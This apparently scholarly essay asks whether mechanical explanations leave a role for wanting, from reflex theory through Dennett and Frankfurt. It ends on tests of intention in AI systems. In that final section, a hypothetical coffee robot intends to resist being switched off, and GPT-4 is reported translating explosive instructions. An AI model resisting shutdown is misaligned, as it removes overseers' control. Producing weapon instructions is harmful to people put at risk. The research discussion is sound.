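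Wei Dai, also replying to Alexander, proposed a different robot that behaves the same way. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns a negative value to blue cells. It fires because it expects firing to leave fewer of them. He asked what such a robot really wants, given that the world isn't a grid of coloured cells. One answer is that it wants fewer blue cells in its model, and poorly understands how the model relates to the world. People's wants can also depend on false beliefs, as when the cook looks for gloves that no longer exist.

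Both robots would fire at the hologram forever, since Wei Dai's robot always predicts success. An engineer could tell them apart only by changing something inside them. If Wei Dai's robot were made to predict that shooting would have no effect, or to assign blue a positive value, it would stop firing. The first robot has no predictions or values to change. If Wei Dai's robot could also learn from its failures, the hologram room would be enough to tell them apart, because that robot would stop firing there.

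The larva's nerve cord, the tortoise, Braitenberg's vehicles and the prosthetic hand all resemble Alexander's robot, as far as anyone has traced their workings. They show that something can approach, avoid, persist and even seem to get hungry without representing a goal. But Wei Dai's robot is also a machine, and it does represent a goal, so these cases can't show that every system that behaves as if it had a goal lacks one. A rat that stops pressing a lever because the food has made it ill is doing what Wei Dai's robot would do after a change in its values. A Braitenberg vehicle could not do this without new wires.

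## Whether a mechanical explanation leaves wanting anything to do

Some claim that wanting explains no behaviour at all. A rat that stops pressing a lever because the food has made it ill seems to be a counterexample, but the rat's brain is a mechanism, as a thermostat is, and there are two arguments that its wants therefore explain nothing. The first starts with the reflex that pulls a hand from a hot stove and extends the same explanation, step by step, to everything that animals and people do. The second, which doesn't depend on reflexes, is that a complete physical explanation of a movement, whatever the mechanism, leaves nothing for a want to explain. People often treat these as one argument, although a person could reject the first and accept the second.

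### From one reflex to all behaviour

The first argument has three premises:

1. A stimulus produces withdrawal from heat through a fixed pathway, and wanting adds nothing to the explanation.
2. Learning only gives an animal more reflexes, by letting new stimuli set off old responses.
3. Complicated behaviour is a chain of reflexes, in which each movement provides the stimulus for the next.

If all three are true, wanting adds nothing to the explanation of any behaviour.

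Ivan Sechenov came to this view through an experiment on withdrawal. He found that putting salt crystals on a frog's exposed midbrain made it slower to pull its foot out of dilute acid, so the brain could inhibit a reflex. In *Reflexes of the Brain* (1863), he used this to explain why people can think without moving. He proposed that a thought is a reflex in which the brain has inhibited the last part, the movement. This was speculative, since the frog experiment provided little evidence about human thought.

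Ivan Pavlov contributed the most to the second premise through his research on digestion in dogs. Some of the dogs' secretions began before any food arrived. Skinner notes that physiologists called these secretions "psychic" because the experimenter couldn't control them. Pavlov found the stimuli responsible, such as sounds that had regularly preceded food, and called the response a conditioned reflex.

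In Pavlov's laboratory, Maria Erofeeva gave a dog electric shocks to the skin, weak at first and then stronger, and followed each one with food. Eventually the dog responded to a strong shock by salivating and turning towards the food, without struggling. Pavlov attributed this to the feeding reflex displacing the defensive one. Another possible explanation is that the dog put up with the shock because it expected food and wanted it. An outcome devaluation test could have distinguished between the two explanations.

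John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, made the conditioned reflex the unit of habit, and thought that when a rat runs a familiar maze, the feel of each movement triggers the next. By then the word "reflex" had become much broader. In a 1916 lecture, Pavlov described a "reflex of purpose", which he illustrated with people's passion for collecting things, so calling behaviour a reflex in this sense does not rule out wanting.

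### The child and the candle

In *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), John Dewey had already questioned the idea of a stimulus on which the argument relies. His example, taken from William James, is a child who reaches for a candle and gets burnt. On the usual analysis, the light is a stimulus that makes the child reach, and the burn is another that makes it pull back its hand. Dewey objected that the sequence begins with the child already looking, not with the light. Looking takes movements of the eyes and head, which help to determine what the child sees. The child keeps looking as it reaches, and what it sees guides its arm. After the burn, it now sees the light as something that means pain on contact.

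Dewey therefore thought of behaviour as a circuit instead of an arc. He also gave the example of a loud noise, which is a different experience for someone reading, hunting, or keeping watch alone on a dark night. What counts as the stimulus depends on what the person is already doing. If a child has sometimes played with bright things, sometimes eaten them and sometimes burnt its fingers, it can't decide whether to reach for a light just by seeing it. The child first has to find out what sort of light it is, and Dewey argued that in doing so the child is still working out what the stimulus is.

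A defender of the reflex can reply that the light is the same whatever the child is doing, just as an experimenter can specify a laser pulse without asking what the participant is thinking. Dewey partly conceded this, since he distinguished a conscious stimulus from a mere physical event. He also accepted that we can speak of stimulus and response in settled instincts and habits, as when the touch of eggs makes a hen sit. Dong and Chen (2022), in *Deweyan Reflex Arc*, point out that he didn't discuss what anatomists then knew about spinal reflexes, and that textbooks still define the reflex arc by its separate parts, as his opponents did. His argument therefore doesn't challenge the circuit claim.

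When Reeves and colleagues shocked people's feet as they walked, the size of the withdrawal depended on the phase of the stride. Even a spinal reflex can therefore depend on what the leg is already doing. The phase of a stride isn't a want, so this doesn't show that wanting matters, but it does mean that identifying the stimulus isn't enough to rule wanting out.

### Swimming rats and fast pianists

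Edward Tolman agreed with Watson that psychologists should study behaviour, but he thought behaviour could itself be purposive. In *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), he looked for two signs of purpose: that an animal persists until it reaches a goal, and that it learns easier ways of getting there.

Two experiments from 1930 favoured Tolman over Watson. D. A. Macfarlane trained rats to swim through a flooded maze, then put in a floor so that they had to run. They still knew the way, although the movements were different. Tolman and Charles Honzik let hungry rats explore a maze with no food in it for ten days. On the eleventh day the rats found food at the end, and the next day they made about as few errors as rats that had found food there all along. They must have learned a good deal about the maze before any reward could strengthen particular movements.

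Edwin Guthrie, who explained learning as the association of cues with movements, complained that Tolman left the rat "buried in thought". The complaint was fair at the time, because Tolman hadn't explained how knowing where the food is makes the rat move. But a model-based learner does choose a movement, by combining what it knows about the consequences of its actions with what those consequences are worth to it now. Tolman's rats are a problem for the second premise because they learned something other than a new trigger for an old response, but their behaviour could still be entirely mechanical.

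*The Reflex Theory and the Psychology of Science* (Clark, 2024) describes a 1929 congress, attended by Pavlov, at which Karl Lashley attacked the idea that reflexes explain what the brain does. Lashley had damaged rats' brains and tested their learning, and he reported that he could not confirm the reflex pathways psychologists had assumed. Pavlov replied in 1932 that nobody knew enough about the brain to learn much by slicing parts off, that the remaining parts might compensate, and that Lashley had no research programme to replace the reflex. Pavlov was right that damage is hard to interpret, as it is in spinal animals, but a theory can inspire thirty years of good experiments without explaining all behaviour.

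Lashley's later argument, from a 1951 paper on serial order, is better because it doesn't rely on brain damage. He observed that a pianist's fingers can make 16 strokes a second in a changing order, which leaves about 62 milliseconds between strokes. Eckert and Riley's participants took about 80 milliseconds to respond with their arm muscles to a shock on the finger, even by reflex. The feel of one stroke therefore comes too late to trigger the next. Typing errors also suggest that people prepare a sequence in advance. Someone who means to type "rapid writing" may type "wrapid", adding the "w" from "writing" before they reach that word.

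This refutes the third premise as a claim about all behaviour. It doesn't show that the pianist wants anything, since the order of a music box's notes is also fixed beforehand.

### Skinner's correlation

B. F. Skinner kept the concept of the reflex but dropped most of what people had meant by it. He argued that Marshall Hall had called movements voluntary mainly when he could find no stimulus for them. As later physiologists found stimuli, they reclassified more behaviour from voluntary to reflex. Pflüger, for example, had postulated a mind in the frog's spinal cord because the frog's leg could respond differently to the same stimulus. Others then traced such variation to signals from the animal's posture, and no longer needed a spinal mind to explain it.

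Skinner concluded that "involuntary", "unlearned" and "unconscious" had never been part of what anyone observed. He defined a reflex as an observed correlation between a stimulus S and a response R:

R = f(S)

The response also changes in other ways. If an experimenter repeats a stimulus at a steady rate, for instance, the response gets weaker. Skinner therefore added a third variable, A, which here is the number of repetitions:

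R = f(S, A)

A physiologist might say that the weakening occurs because some substance runs out where the nerve cells meet. Skinner held that describing behaviour requires only the rule for how R changes. He even denied that "the flexion reflex" exists independently of our observations. How far a dog's leg bends depends on the position of its body and on whether its other leg has support. An experimenter can cut nerves until these factors no longer affect the response, or average over many trials, but the resulting "reflex" depends partly on which method she chose.

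On this definition, the general claim that all behaviour is a function of the forces acting on the organism excludes very little, even if it is true. Skinner called the claim a hypothesis, not an observation. A cook who sets off for the table when she hears the guests sit down, and stops when she hears them leave, shows a correlation between stimulus and response. How much she wants them to eat could be one of the values of A, and Skinner later treated hunger as a variable of this kind.

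Skinner's caution limits what he can explain, because a correlation may not tell us why something happens. A falling barometer is correlated with storms but doesn't cause them. Alexander's blue-minimizing robot and Wei Dai's version of it fire at the same objects, so both satisfy the same R = f(S), but one contains a prediction and a value and the other contains neither. To find out whether a system wants anything, we have to examine the machinery that Skinner set aside.

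### Huxley's automata

The second argument applies however complicated this machinery is. Marcus (2001) gives the example of a woman in an audience who raises her hand. We say that she raises it because she intends to ask a question. But if we followed the physiological process that ends with her hand in the air, it would be hard to find a point at which her intention was needed.

Thomas Huxley gave the best-known early version in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). He began with a man whose spinal cord has been cut in the middle of the back. The man can't feel his legs or move them at will, but they draw up vigorously if someone tickles his soles. Huxley was willing to call this movement purposive, because it takes the feet away from what irritates them, but he thought consciousness had nothing to do with it. He then described a frog without the front part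 of its brain. If a person slowly turns over the hand the frog is sitting on, it climbs carefully over the edge and ends up on the back of the hand.

Huxley's most striking case was a French sergeant who had been shot in the head in battle. Every few weeks the sergeant entered an abnormal state that lasted 15 to 30 hours. He walked, smoked, dressed and went to bed at his usual times, but showed no sign of pain when someone stuck pins into him, and drank vinegar as readily as water. Huxley admitted that nobody could tell directly whether the man was conscious. He argued only that the frog shows the man may not have been.

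Huxley concluded from such cases that consciousness is a by-product. He said an animal's consciousness affects its body no more than a steam whistle affects a locomotive's engine, a comparison The Spectator quoted in November 1874. He said the same of people, whom he called conscious automata.

The evidence shows at most that some purposive movements happen without consciousness. Huxley then argued that machinery capable of so much "might well do all", but even if it could, that wouldn't show that consciousness never causes movement. James's *Are We Automata?* (1879) likens feeling, on Huxley's theory, to a traveller's shadow, which has no effect on his steps. James later raised another difficulty. If feelings have no effects, it is a strange coincidence that burning hurts and eating is pleasant, because an animal that enjoyed being burnt would behave just as sensibly. Huxley could answer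 that the nervous states that drive withdrawal happen to be the ones that produce pain, but he would then need to explain why they do.

Huxley was arguing about consciousness, and wanting need not be conscious. In one of his abnormal states, the sergeant wrote to his general recommending himself for a medal. If he did this unconsciously, then presumably he unconsciously wanted a medal. His drinking vinegar is better evidence that he lacked ordinary wants, since he drank it regardless of its value to him.

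### Malcolm's man on the ladder

Norman Malcolm's version threatens unconscious wants as well. Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, imagines a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto the roof. He also imagines a finished science of the nervous system with laws of the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m". His argument runs roughly as follows:

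1. These laws give sufficient causes for every movement that no outside force produces.
2. They don't mention wants or intentions.
3. So the man would have climbed in exactly the same way even if he hadn't wanted his hat.
4. Something causes a movement only if the movement would not have happened without it.
5. So wanting the hat did not cause him to climb, and the same holds for every other want and movement.

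Malcolm didn't think that neuroscience could disprove the principles we use to explain each other's actions. If a man wants his hat, believes that he has to climb to get it, and nothing interferes, then he climbs. If he didn't, we would say that he didn't really want it. Malcolm held that this is true because of what "want" means, so no experiment could refute it. An experiment could only show that it never applies to anyone. He also found it incoherent to suppose that people have wants that never affect what they do. On his view, then, if the neural theory is true, nobody wants anything. Malcolm therefore doubted that we can even conceive of the theory being true of us, since asserting it is an intentional act.

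The mistake seems to be in step 3. A neural state is enough to produce the climb, but it doesn't follow that the man would have climbed without wanting his hat. That would follow only if he could have been in the same neural state without wanting it. Similarly, the motion of the molecules in a hot pan is enough to burn a finger, but the pan wouldn't have burnt anyone if it had been cool, because its molecules would have been moving more slowly.

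In Malcolm's comparison, a man turns a doorknob and the door opens, but a hidden electric motor has opened it and his turning the knob made no difference. Malcolm thinks the nervous system bypasses our intentions in the same way. He may be right about a fast withdrawal from heat. If the cook has just decided to drop the dish when a spinal reflex opens her hand, her decision makes no difference, since the hand was opening anyway. But when she carries the dish to the table, no second mechanism bypasses her decision, because the activity in her brain is how the decision moves her legs.

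### Wanting as part of the mechanism

That answer assumes that a want can be something in the brain. Identity theorists such as J. J. C. Smart held that mental states are brain states, as lightning is an electrical discharge. In 1963 Donald Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if it also causes it. The cook may have two reasons for going to the dining room, to deliver the dish and to escape the heat of the kitchen, but go because of only one. In 1970 Davidson added a weaker identity claim than Smart's, that each mental event is also a physical event, although no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones.

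Malcolm had two replies to identity theories. His first was that to confirm that an intention is a brain process, we would have to discover that it is located in the brain, which he thought meaningless. This reply is weak, because a pocket calculator's addition has no location apart from its circuits, but nobody concludes that the circuits would give the same answer without the addition. His second reply was that intending to climb and being in a certain neural state are different properties, even if one event has both.

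Jaegwon Kim later developed a similar point into what is probably the most serious objection to Davidson. An event can have properties that make no difference to a given effect. In Fred Dretske's example, a soprano sings a word on a high note that shatters a glass, but the glass would have broken whatever the word meant. Similarly, the cook's brain state may move her legs because of its electrical properties, and the fact that it is a want for the guests to eat may make no difference to the movement.

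Stephen Yablo suggested in 1992 that a want can explain an action better than the particular brain state that led to it. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet was sufficient, but "because it was red" is the better explanation, since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Similarly, the cook would still have carried the dish if a few of her neurons had fired differently, as long as she wanted to feed the guests, but not if she had wanted them to go home. So the want made the difference. This seems convincing, but someone would have to establish that the various brain states that lead her to the table all favour the guests' eating, and don't merely set off the same routine.

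### Wanting as the reason for the wiring

Dretske's own answer, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), begins with two kinds of cause. When a room gets cold and a thermostat turns on the furnace, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause. Dretske calls the electrician who connected the thermostat a structuring cause, because the wiring is why the cold turns on the furnace and not the lights.

Dretske thinks learning can do the wiring that the electrician did. Suppose a state of a child's brain indicates a nearby flame. After a burn, this state comes to control the movements that keep the child's hand away, and it does so because it indicates a flame. What the state is about therefore explains why it has those effects, whereas the meaning of the soprano's word did not explain the word's effects. The spinal withdrawal reflex doesn't qualify, because it was wired by evolution, not by the child's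 own learning.

One difficulty is that the explanation concerns the past, while the wiring, once in place, will move the hand whatever its history. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of himself. On Dretske's account, this duplicate would at first want nothing, although it would behave exactly as Davidson did. It seems more reasonable to say the duplicate wants things if its present states lead it to favour some outcomes and select actions accordingly. The history would then be evidence of how such states usually arise without being part of what they are.

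Dretske's condition is also easy to meet. The spinal rats that learned to keep a leg bent presumably meet it, and so does any habit. So an explanation of the wiring shows how a want could come to affect behavior, but we can't use it to tell a want from a habit.

### Patterns that physics would miss

Daniel Dennett defends the idea of wanting without locating it in a particular part of the brain. Taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett imagines a Martian that can predict the movement of every particle on Earth, and a person who hears a woman's side of a telephone conversation. The person learns that the woman's husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and will buy wine on the way, and predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and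 two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, after an enormous calculation. But unless it also thinks in terms of wants, it won't notice that the two men would have arrived by another road if the usual one had been closed.

Dennett thinks that such patterns are real, and that wanting something just is behaving in a way that we can reliably predict by taking this stance. The usual objection is that this view attributes wants to too many things, because we can also predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room to be warm, or even a lectern by saying that it wants to stay where it is. Ned Block sharpened the objection in 1981 by imagining a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an immense table prepared in advance. We could predict its replies very well by taking the stance, but nothing in the machine would weigh one outcome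 against another. Dennett can answer that such a table would be too large to exist. That is true, but he would then be conceding that what goes on inside matters when we infer a want from successful predictions.

### One goal and many mechanisms

Jonathan Bennett shares Dennett's interest in patterns but is stricter about which of them count. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he considers three ways to justify explaining an animal's behaviour by its wants. The first, Descartes's, is to find movements that have no physical explanation, but there are none. The second is to say that we use wants only because we don't yet know the physical explanation, which Bennett finds a sad defence. He prefers the third, which is that wants can group cases that no single physical explanation covers.

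Under Bennett's unity condition, a system has wants only if some class of its behaviour falls under a single goal and does not also fall under a single mechanical generalisation. A thermostat does not meet this condition. We can describe it as trying to keep the room at about 68 °F, but the fact that its switch closes at 66 °F and opens at 70 °F covers exactly the same cases. Bennett concludes that describing the thermostat in terms of wants may be stimulating but is false.

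Bennett asks us to imagine that a chameleon catches flies through one fairly simple mechanism, in which the position of the fly fixes the movement of the tongue. Most people would say something like "Oh, so that's all it was!", and he takes this as evidence for his condition. Another animal might stalk, dig, climb or keep still to get food, depending on what it sees, smells or hears. Its inputs share only the fact that each is evidence of how to get food, and its movements share only the fact that each is likely to get it. This lets us predict that the animal will go after a rabbit somehow, even if we can't predict which muscles it will use.

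Davidson objected that, on Bennett's view, an animal could lose its wants when a scientist discovered how it works. Bennett replied that the test is whether a single mechanism exists, regardless of whether anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that an animal with only one way of catching flies might still want them. Bennett disagrees if one kind of movement always follows one kind of sensory input, but he would accept that the animal wants flies if many different clues led to the same movement.

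Peacocke's objection is stronger than Bennett allows. A paralysed person who can only blink may do so in response to just one kind of sound, a nurse's bell. She may still want the water that the blink brings, and would stop blinking if someone told her it was poisoned. Bennett can say that this warning is another kind of input, so the wider class of her behaviour meets his condition. But an observer who never gave the warning would not see this. The condition works well only if we include what the system would do in situations that haven't arisen.

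Whether a mechanical explanation leaves any role for wanting is also a matter of degree, as Bennett says. The spinal frogs made many different movements when they aimed their feet at an irritated limb. But one circuit that combines the place of the irritation with the angles of the joints might produce them all, and Bennett allows a single mechanism to have a few adjustable settings. He would probably not say that the frog's spinal cord wants anything, though he might be less sure if it had a few more such circuits.

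### Frankfurt's spider

Bennett looks at a whole class of behaviour, whereas Harry Frankfurt, in a 1978 paper, looked at a single movement while it is going on. Davidson had distinguished what a person does from what merely happens to her by asking whether the movement came from her intention or her reasons. One problem is that the right reasons can cause a movement in the wrong way. In Davidson's example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought so unnerves him that his hand opens. His want has caused the movement that would satisfy it, but he didn't let go intentionally. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that such cases are a good reason to give up causal theories and ask instead whether the agent was in control.

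Frankfurt answered that an agent acts when she guides the movement. She needn't intervene, since a driver coasting downhill is still driving if he is ready to brake or steer. An agent doesn't have to be a person either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a spider walking across a table directly controls its legs, and the movements have a purpose for the spider. If a boy ties strings to its legs and pulls them, they move but the spider isn't walking. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* quotes Frankfurt's claim that the same contrast exists in people. If spiders have no intentions, intention can't be what distinguishes actions from mere movements.

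Perhaps spiders do have intentions, as *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* suggests in reply. A more basic problem is how to tell when the agent guides a movement and when only something inside her does. Frankfurt thought that the pupil of the eye adjusts for a purpose, but that a mechanism in the person guides it, not the person herself. This is plausible, but the person consists of mechanisms too, and he doesn't explain what makes some of them count as her. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticizes recent versions of the theory, which try to do without psychological states as causes. It may be impossible to do without them altogether, since the obvious difference between the cook's arm and her pupil is that her arm responds to what she wants.

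### Two kinds of purposive action

Stephen Butterfill thinks philosophers have gone wrong by looking for one kind of purposive action. In *Two kinds of purposive action*, he first sets aside responses, which include reflexes and learned reactions to stimuli. Some of the remaining behaviour is purposive but unreflective. For example, a person who sees the last bus about to leave starts running. There are good reasons to run, since she might reach the bus in time or the driver might see her and wait, but she may not be aware of any. Other actions are done for reasons, meaning the agent acts partly because she is aware of something as a reason.

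Butterfill connects these with two theories that philosophers usually treat as rivals. Suppose that Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. She likes lilies, and she also likes being given flowers of any kind, so either fact could be his reason. On what Butterfill calls the Mentalist view, which he associates with Davidson, Ashwin's reason depends on what he had in mind. On the Teleologist view, it depends on the function of his action, meaning what has to be true for such an action to succeed in the normal way. Butterfill argues that each theory is right about one kind of action.

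Butterfill's evidence for unreflective purpose is a rat that has learned to press a lever for sugar solution and then becomes averse to the solution through illness. When returned to the lever, it presses as hard as before until it encounters the solution again. Butterfill argues that an association can't explain the continued pressing, because the rat now associates the lever with something it is averse to. He argues that the rat might still press in order to get sugar, though, if it doesn't yet know about its aversion.

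Butterfill's simplified version of the test is weaker than he suggests, because a model-free learner's stored value for pressing the lever would also keep the rat pressing it. He leaves out controls that Dickinson and Balleine used in the work he describes.

Butterfill's evidence for the other kind is the example of Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress Ayesha although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Tom is being irrational by his own standards, and Butterfill argues that we can't make sense of this if Tom's only reasons are the conditions under which such an action normally works. Tom may not be fully aware of what he knows at the moment he pulls out, but people do sometimes act against reasons they could state, and neither a thermostat nor, as far as anyone can tell, a rat does so.

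### A thermostat, a hand and a cook

None of the three philosophers discusses the cook with the hot dish, and their accounts don't measure quite the same thing. Bennett's condition concerns wants, Frankfurt's concerns action, and Butterfill's concerns purposes and reasons. Applied to the same cases, they give roughly these results:

| | Bennett | Frankfurt | Butterfill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat turns on the heating | No want, because one rule about its switch covers every case | No action, unless a thermostat can count as an agent | No purposive action, because it has only one thing it can do |
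| A hand jerks back from a flame | No want, because one kind of movement follows one kind of input | Not the person's action at first, but hers once she can stop or redirect it | A response, not a purposive action |
| A cook carries a hot dish to the table | A want, if she would use other means when circumstances changed | An action, even if she is thinking about something else | Purposive, and done for a reason only if she is aware of the reason |

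Frankfurt and Bennett agree that the thermostat and the first part of the withdrawal don't qualify, and disagree mainly about borderline cases. Half a second after a person's hand leaves the flame, it may still be moving in the same direction. On Frankfurt's account, this movement can already be her own action, because she could now redirect it. For Bennett, it depends on whether her movements serve a goal in a variety of situations, which a single withdrawal can't show.

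Frankfurt, Bennett and Butterfill would differ further over a cook who has carried the same dish along the same path every Sunday for twenty years. Frankfurt would count her walk as an action as long as she would steady the dish if it tipped. Bennett would be less sure if one familiar routine covered everything she did, although he might change his mind if she walked around a chair in the doorway. For Butterfill, she could be acting with a purpose or producing a learned response that looks the same. If she hears before she sets off that the guests have cancelled, and walks to the empty table anyway, at least that Sunday's walk was a habit.

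## Behavioural tests of intention in trained AI systems

People who argue about artificial intelligence often skip behavioural tests, such as the cancelled dinner, and argue from a comparison with the reflex instead. Some say that a trained model only turns inputs into outputs, as the spinal cord turns heat into a movement, and so intends nothing. Others reply that people are mechanisms too, so being a mechanism can't rule out intention in a machine.

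The first argument is right about how these systems work. A trained model is a large set of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted. After training, these numbers determine how the model responds to an input, apart from some randomness. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, continues a text piece by piece. But the cook's brain also turns inputs into outputs. The second argument removes this objection to machine intentions, but it is not evidence that machines have them.

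Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review the debate and find "no strong evidence" that language models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. They accept that such systems can pursue human-specified goals with some autonomy, and call them "agentic tools". They also cite an experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people who watched triangles and circles move about a screen described pursuit, fear and escape. Our impression that a chatbot is trying to do something is therefore poor evidence that it is, and a useful test needs a definition of intention that a system can fail to meet.

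### Bob sets fire to his garage

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a definition. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome that its action caused if making a different action certain to cause the same outcome would make that action just as good for the agent.

In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Suppose that the payout is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 4, and he doesn't care about the car. The fire is then worth 10 − 4 = 6 to him, and we can compare this with leaving the garage alone:

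| What happens even if Bob lights no fire | Value to Bob of lighting no fire | Value to Bob of the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6 |
| The insurer pays him | 10 | 6 |
| Something else destroys Alice's car | 0 | 6 |
| Lightning burns down the garage, and the insurer pays | 6 | 6 |

If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to be wrecked anyway, he would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. The last row shows that he intends the garage to burn, as a means to the money. Ward and colleagues make the same point with a robot that fetches coffee. It intends to get the beans and work the machine, and if someone tries to switch it off before it has finished, it intends to resist.

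The full definition uses a structural causal influence model, which is a diagram of causes and effects that marks the agent's decision and what the agent values. An agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision to the outcome and on to something the agent values. No arrow runs from Alice's car to anything that Bob values. If π is the policy the agent follows (its rule for what to do in each situation), π′ is an alternative policy and U is the value to the agent, the main condition is

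E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with the outcomes Y fixed as they would be under π]

where E stands for the expected value. The set Y must also contain nothing unnecessary. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and that no one of these reasons would be enough. Suppose that any two of them would be. Guaranteeing one outcome would then not stop her giving, but guaranteeing any two would, because the third isn't worth the money on its own. Each outcome belongs to a pair of this kind, so she intends all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend this, because leaving it out of Y makes no difference.

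The definition assumes that we know which events are the agent's decisions. If we count Davidson's climber losing his grip as a decision, the definition wrongly implies that he intended to drop the other man. We can use it to work out what an agent intends by an action, but we first need some other reason to think that the movement was an action.

### Coins, bananas and an ambulance

To apply the definition directly, we would have to know what an agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an observer fixes the outcome and sees whether the agent's policy changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always adopts the best policy when its circumstances change and switches policies only when it gains by doing so. Few real systems meet these conditions, and Ward and colleagues concede that the behavioural version may attribute intentions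 to a very broad range of systems.

A good test of intention guarantees a future outcome without removing the signal that normally triggers the response. A thermostat turns the furnace off once the room is warm, but that isn't evidence that it intended to warm the room, because the cold that triggers its switch is also gone. If the room is still cold but someone is about to light a fire that will heat it, the thermostat turns the furnace on anyway, because its switch responds only to the present temperature. Pflüger's frog would presumably go on wiping its thigh even if the experimenter was about to rinse it.

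Ward and colleagues apply their test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Agents trained on this version kept running to the end even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of them. Getting the coin made no difference to what they did, so it wasn't a sufficient reason for running to the right. Agents trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of them, and Ward and colleagues conclude that these agents intended to get the coin. This second result is weaker evidence than the first, because an agent that steers towards anything that looks like a coin would do the same, much as Hammond and Miessner's electric dog steered towards a lamp.

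They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 meant its first answer to get the user to seek help. Unlike the thermostat, GPT-4 responded to news of a future event, the ambulance's arrival.

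In another conversation, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana for breakfast, it simply agreed, but if he had suggested an apple, it went on hinting. The apple is a useful control because it shows that mentioning a fruit was not enough to stop the hints. The aspirin test has no such control, but an experimenter could have added one by saying that an ambulance was on its way to a neighbour, to see whether the word "ambulance" alone changed the advice.

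In a third example, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead not have connected the French text with the explosive until the user named it, or that naming it may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive. Most tests of this kind have the same problem, because experimenters can usually fix an outcome for a language model only by telling it about that outcome.

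These were demonstrations on one model that is now old, and each consisted of a few exchanges. Their lasting value is in the method.

### Intent without a model of consequences

The CoinRun agents were model-free, meaning that they had learned which moves tended to be rewarded but not what the moves would lead to. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that such agents can still act with intent. Their title refers to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, analytical thinking (System 2). After training, a model-free agent looks up what to do in its present situation. Ashton and Franklin compare this with the way a person recognises a familiar situation and repeats what worked before.

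Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Much of what people do is fast and habitual.
2. We still regard a good deal of it as intentional. As Davidson observed, people don't deliberate every time they act intentionally.
3. So intention doesn't require planning at the time of acting.
4. A definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff doesn't mention planning either. A person acts with the intention of bringing about X if she wants X, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief.
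5. An agent whose training rewarded it for X could plausibly meet these conditions.

The first four steps seem right, but the last has two problems. First, the reward is used only in training. It is evidence of what the trainers wanted and helps explain how the agent came to act as it does, but it doesn't show whether the finished agent wants anything. Second, a model-free agent may have nothing that corresponds to the belief in Duff's definition, because a stored value for pressing a lever doesn't include the information that pressing brings food.

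The comparison with human habits has a similar weakness. Ashton and Franklin rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that a habitual action can be intentional if the person consciously formed a relevant intention in the past. The cook who has carried the same dish every Sunday for twenty years once decided to feed her guests. A model-free agent has no such decision in its past, unless we count its trainers' decisions.

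Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that psychologists disagree about whether there are two systems. They note that courts have acquitted people who did something in their sleep, and that a model-free agent may lack intent too if it resembles a sleepwalker more than a person acting from habit. Their argument succeeds against the claim that intention always requires deliberation. But they haven't shown that a model-free agent has states that represent outcomes, and without such states it is hard to see what it would intend.

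Language models are hard to place in either category because training sets their responses in advance, as it does for a model-free agent, but some of these responses are written predictions and plans. We therefore can't tell from how a language model was trained whether its behaviour depends on consequences, so we have to test what it does.

### How hard a model tries

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

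GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result with the model's own abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give 15 centimetres on average, and the model would reach 18 if it fully used its abilities. It actually reaches 17, so its score is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model with poor abilities can score 1 if it makes full use of them.

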